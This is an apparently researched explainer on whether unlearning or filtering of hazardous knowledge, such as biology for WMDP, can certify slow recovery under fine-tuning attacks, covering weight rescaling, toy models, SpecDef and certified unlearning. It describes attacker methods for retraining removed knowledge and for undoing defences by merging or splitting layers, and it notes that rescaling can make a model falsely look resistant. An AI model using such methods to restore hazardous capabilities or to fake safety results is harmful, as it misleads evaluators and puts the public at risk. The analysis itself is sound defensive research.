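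Two models that compute the same output can train at different speeds. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, $q$ and $k$, both equal to 1, and the attacker wants to raise the product to 2. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(qk-2)^2$ and the step size is 0.01. One update moves both weights to 1.01, so the product rises to about 1.02. If the weights are instead $q = 8$ and $k = 1/8$, the product is still 1, but one update with the same step size raises it to about 1.64. This is because $k$'s gradient is proportional to $q$, so it is eight times as large, and each change in $k$ has eight times the effect on the product.

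Multiplying one group of weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the other by $\alpha$ has the same effect on plain gradient descent as keeping the original weights but dividing the first group's step size by $\alpha^2$ and multiplying the second group's by $\alpha^2$.

Since rewriting leaves the information unchanged, a certificate based only on information must give every version of the model the same minimum. That minimum can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest version:

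$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \min_{g}\,\tau(T_g(\theta); A),$$

where each $T_g$ is one way of rewriting the weights without changing the outputs.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model that they had trained to sort news stories and then made to unlearn the difference between world news and business news. In a single run, multiplying the model's query weights by 32 and dividing its key weights by 32 cut recovery from 280 updates to 25. The attacker used the best of three step sizes for each version, which was the largest in both cases, so an even larger step might have sped up recovery in the original version too.

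### No information and one update

Despite the limit above, a certificate could still be useful if even the fastest version recovers slowly. To rule that out, Rosati and colleagues built a model that contains none of the information but still recovers immediately.

The input $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the right answer is $y = x$. The model has one weight, $a$, and outputs $ax$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it outputs zero for every input and reveals nothing about the answer. Because $x^2 = 1$, the attacker's loss is

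$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2.$$

Its gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$. One update with a step size of 1 gives $a = 1$, and the model is then right every time.

The same example applies to filtering. A developer could train other weights on harmless data, and $a$ would stay at zero because the data contained no harmful examples. Both kinds of information are then zero, so no certificate based on either can guarantee that this attack needs more than one update.

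If we add a second weight, so that the output is $abx$, two models that have lost the same information can recover at very different speeds. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the model outputs zero and recovers in one update. It also outputs zero when both weights are zero, but then both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. An attacker who looked at the weights could get training to work again by slightly changing one of them, so setting both to zero isn't a good defence either.

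These examples are extremely simple, but a capable model may resemble them. The one-weight model only has to learn to use information already in its input. Similarly, a language model that has never seen a paper on a particular virus may still have learned enough other biology to learn the paper's contents quickly.

A larger experiment by Rosati and colleagues is less convincing. They trained a classifier on top of a 160-million-parameter language model to sort news stories into four topics, then set one of the classifier's weight matrices to zero, so that every story produced the same output. Retraining that matrix brought accuracy to at least 70% after a median of one update. But they had trained the matrices on either side of it for the same task and left them in place, so the classifier's weights still held information about the topics even though its output did not. By Deeb and Roger's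 test, which looks for information anywhere in the weights, this would be suppression rather than removal.

### A tiny trace of the answer

The reverse can also happen, so that a model holds complete information about an answer and is still slow to recover it. In another one-weight example, the weight $\theta$ is itself the model's prediction and starts at zero. One harmful example has the answer $Y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, and every safe example has the answer zero. Each training step moves $\theta$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the current example's answer. If $m$ safe examples follow the harmful one, the final weight is

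$$\theta = \eta\,(1-\eta)^m\,Y.$$

Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ and $m = 20$. The harmful example moves the weight to $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and each of the 20 safe examples then halves it, leaving about $+0.0000005$ or $-0.0000005$. The prediction is practically zero, but the weight's sign still reveals the answer.

Now suppose an attacker trains on the harmful example until the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - Y)^2$ is at most 0.01, with each update moving $\theta$ a tenth of the remaining distance to $Y$.

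| When the model saw the harmful example | Final weight | Information about the answer | Updates to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before 20 safe examples | ±0.0000005 | Complete | 19 |
| Last, after 20 safe examples | ±0.5 | Complete | 12 |
| Never | 0 | None | 19 |

The first two models hold the same information but differ in recovery time. The first and third recover equally slowly, although only one of them holds the answer.

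Such a small trace probably wouldn't survive in a published model, because saving weights in the common bf16 format rounds away much larger changes to weights of ordinary size. Still, the order of training seems to matter in real models. When Rosati and colleagues moved a fixed block of training to different points in a small language model's training, the model generally recovered the material faster if the block came later. They didn't measure how much information remained in each case.

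### What removal still guarantees

In the one-update example, the attacker's data contains the answer. If the rule had been $y = -x$, one update from the same released weight of zero would have fit that rule too. The attacker is therefore teaching the model something new, and the proof shows only that this can be fast.

An attacker who doesn't already have the answer can do no better than guess, whatever computation they run, if the weights and the attacker's data together hold no information about it. Completely removing an isolated fact from the weights therefore protects it from people who ask questions, read the weights or fine-tune the model on unrelated facts. The former hospital clerk who kept some patient records couldn't use them to recover the others unless the records were related. Rosati and colleagues agree that their results don't remove the limits on what an attacker can read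 from a released model.

The proof matters most for hazardous biology, where the attacker can download the relevant papers. In that case, removing information from the model protects only by making the model slow to learn from those papers, and even removing all of the information doesn't guarantee that.

### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues also tested their argument on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one trained on strictly filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The attacker trained all the weights on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions, using plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. Each run made one pass through these questions in 293 updates. The other 100 questions served as a held-out test. The table gives average accuracies over three runs that differed only in the order of the questions.

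| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Median updates to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling the filtered model's query and key weights in one pass, with no extra data, closed the gap in training accuracy. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had already been trained on all the hazardous text. A developer could evidently use this method to make a model look resistant without removing anything.

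Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Later in the paper they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, which is much easier to defend.

Held-out accuracy is a better measure of what the model learned than training accuracy, which a model can raise partly by memorizing answers. Rescaling reduced the gap in held-out accuracy by about three-fifths, from 14.7 points to 6. Three runs on only 100 questions are too few to tell whether the remaining gap is real.

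The experiment also compares a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model that was not sped up. By the paper's own argument, the comparison should be between the fastest version of each. A sped-up unfiltered model might have been faster again.

The models may also have improved partly by learning to pick the longest answer, rather than by learning biology. This attack used the full set of questions, including the ones that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped as too easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and the filtered model scored 45.3% before rescaling.

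Finally, the attack was far smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' original one, which ran for about 10,000 steps. Before any rescaling, the filtered model took only 25 updates longer than the unfiltered one to reach 60% training accuracy, and the researchers checked accuracy only every 25 updates. Because this test barely detected filtering's advantage, it can't show that the advantage was an illusion.

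An earlier experiment suggests that filtering slows an attacker, but also that the attacker's settings matter a great deal. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned the filtered model and several unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. The table shows how many updates each model took to pass 60% accuracy on the biology questions.

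| Model | Starting accuracy | Updates at step size 0.00001 | Updates at step size 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no unlearning | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
| Llama with RMU | 25.9% | 30 | 23 |
| Llama with NPO and SAM | 27.5% | 43 | 63 |
| Llama with TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, filtered | 40.8% | Not within 510 | 126 |

The filtered model resisted retraining longest at both step sizes. It had trained on much less text than Llama, which may partly explain this. Tripling the smaller step size was enough to retrain it in 126 updates, so a test using only the smaller step might have suggested that it was very hard to retrain. TAR seemed even more resistant at a step size of 0.000001, staying at about 31% after 510 updates.

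### What a guarantee would need

A certificate of slow recovery has to limit how much progress an attacker can make. If no allowed update could lower the loss by more than $\Delta$, then

$$\tau \ge \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \kappa}{\Delta}.$$

For example, if the loss has to fall from 3 to 1 and no update can lower it by more than 0.001, recovery takes at least 2,000 updates. Such a limit is hard to prove because it has to hold at every point that training might reach, for every optimizer, step size and rewriting of the weights on the agreed list. Measuring the gradient of the released model isn't enough, because the gradient changes during training and an attacker can enlarge it by rescaling the weights.

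Rosati and colleagues prove conditions under which an attacker is certain to succeed within a certain number of updates. This is an upper bound on recovery time, so it doesn't guarantee that recovery is slow. They leave open whether a certificate might be easier to prove for attacks whose steps don't depend on how the model is parameterized, such as natural gradient descent.

According to Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, no earlier defence against fine-tuning came with a theoretical guarantee. They proposed one that does, SpecDef, which makes a model slow to train without changing its outputs. It greatly enlarges the effect of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the enlargement. The loss then curves so sharply that a normal training step overshoots and breaks the model. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attack that used AdamW on an unlearned Llama model broke it within a few dozen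 updates, though some attacks with another optimizer, Muon, lasted for hundreds.

The guarantee holds only against an attacker who trains the model as published. An attacker who notices the extra layers can multiply them back into the originals. Even if the developer hid them better, the attacker could split each enlarged matrix across several layers. Splitting it across four layers turns a multiplier of 10,000 into four multipliers of 10. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved that this kind of attack works against a broad class of defences that slow training, and that the resources it needs grow only in proportion to the number of added layers.

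No certificate could guarantee that recovery is impossible. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at most make recovery sufficiently burdensome. A useful certificate would therefore also have to estimate how much money, data and skill a given number of updates requires, since 2,000 updates on a small model may cost very little.

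### Certified unlearning

Researchers do have a formal theory of "certified" unlearning, but it certifies something else. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use the standard definition. Let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning and $\theta'$ the weights from a reference procedure that never used the forget set. Both are partly random. For any set $O$ of possible weights, the method must satisfy

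$$\Pr[U(\theta) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta' \in O] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, nobody can tell the unlearned model from the reference. If $\varepsilon = 1$, any outcome is at most about 2.7 times as likely with one as with the other, apart from the small allowance $\delta$.

To apply this definition to recovery, let $O$ be the set of weights from which a given attack succeeds within 100 updates. The unlearned model's probability of recovering that fast is then at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the reference's, plus $\delta$. But this doesn't limit how fast the reference recovers. Retraining without the forget set meets the definition perfectly, and so does the filtered version of the one-weight model, which recovers in one update.

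The certificate would still be valuable for privacy if it were available for large models. Koloskova and colleagues obtain it by training on the retain set while limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise to every weight, until the noise hides the influence of the forget set. They tested the method on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, and on small networks attached to a larger, fixed network. On the 20,000-weight classifier, the method reached a given accuracy with roughly a fifth to a half less training than retraining from scratch.

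The total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. With the same noise on each weight, a model with 8 billion weights would receive about 630 times as much in total as the 20,000-weight classifier. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports that the method cut even a small image model's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 steps of ordinary training didn't repair it. Adding the noise to one block of weights at a time greatly reduced the damage, but those tests were also on small image tasks.

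They also identify a more basic obstacle, which is that the original certificate holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If the procedure produced a good model much faster than retraining, a developer could start it from random weights and get a nearly equally good model just as quickly, so the procedure would itself be a faster way to retrain. Dolgova and Stich avoid this problem by assuming that the original and retrained models are close together, but developers then have to estimate the distance between them.

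No method offers such a certificate for gradient-based unlearning of a large language model. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) found none that scales to models with 7 billion or more parameters, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found no practical guarantees at that scale.

Developers can get formal guarantees for somewhat smaller language models if they plan for this before training. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded every detail of a training run, then replayed it without the unwanted examples. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the result matched a separately run reference bit for bit. The replay has to start from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on any of the unwanted data. If those examples are scattered through the training run, the developer has to repeat nearly all of it.

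Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy, which limits how much any one piece of text can affect the weights. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \leq 2$ for each 1,024-token sequence, so including or leaving out a sequence changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny $\delta$. The researchers detected no memorized training text. But the model is much weaker than ordinary ones, scoring 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size.

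The guarantee also weakens quickly when a fact is repeated. By the usual rule, $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of sequences, so ten sequences that state the same address give an $\varepsilon$ of 20 and a factor of about 485 million. Differential privacy gives no meaningful protection to thousands of papers on a pathogen, and it is designed to let a model learn what many documents have in common.

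Without a proof, developers can still check an unlearned model against one retrained without the data. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, did this for records added by fine-tuning. In a common test, an attacker tries to tell forgotten records from records the model never saw, and a score of 0.5, the same as guessing, counts as successful forgetting. On one dataset, a model retrained without the records failed this test with a score of 0.12, probably because the two groups of records differed in ways unrelated to training.

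Gulati and Wunder tested gradient ascent, NPO and an older method called SCRUB on a dataset and model for which the retrained model did pass. They combined the first two methods with training on the retain set. They required that each unlearned model not reveal which records had been unlearned, change mainly on those records and stay about as useful as before. None of the settings they tried met all three conditions.
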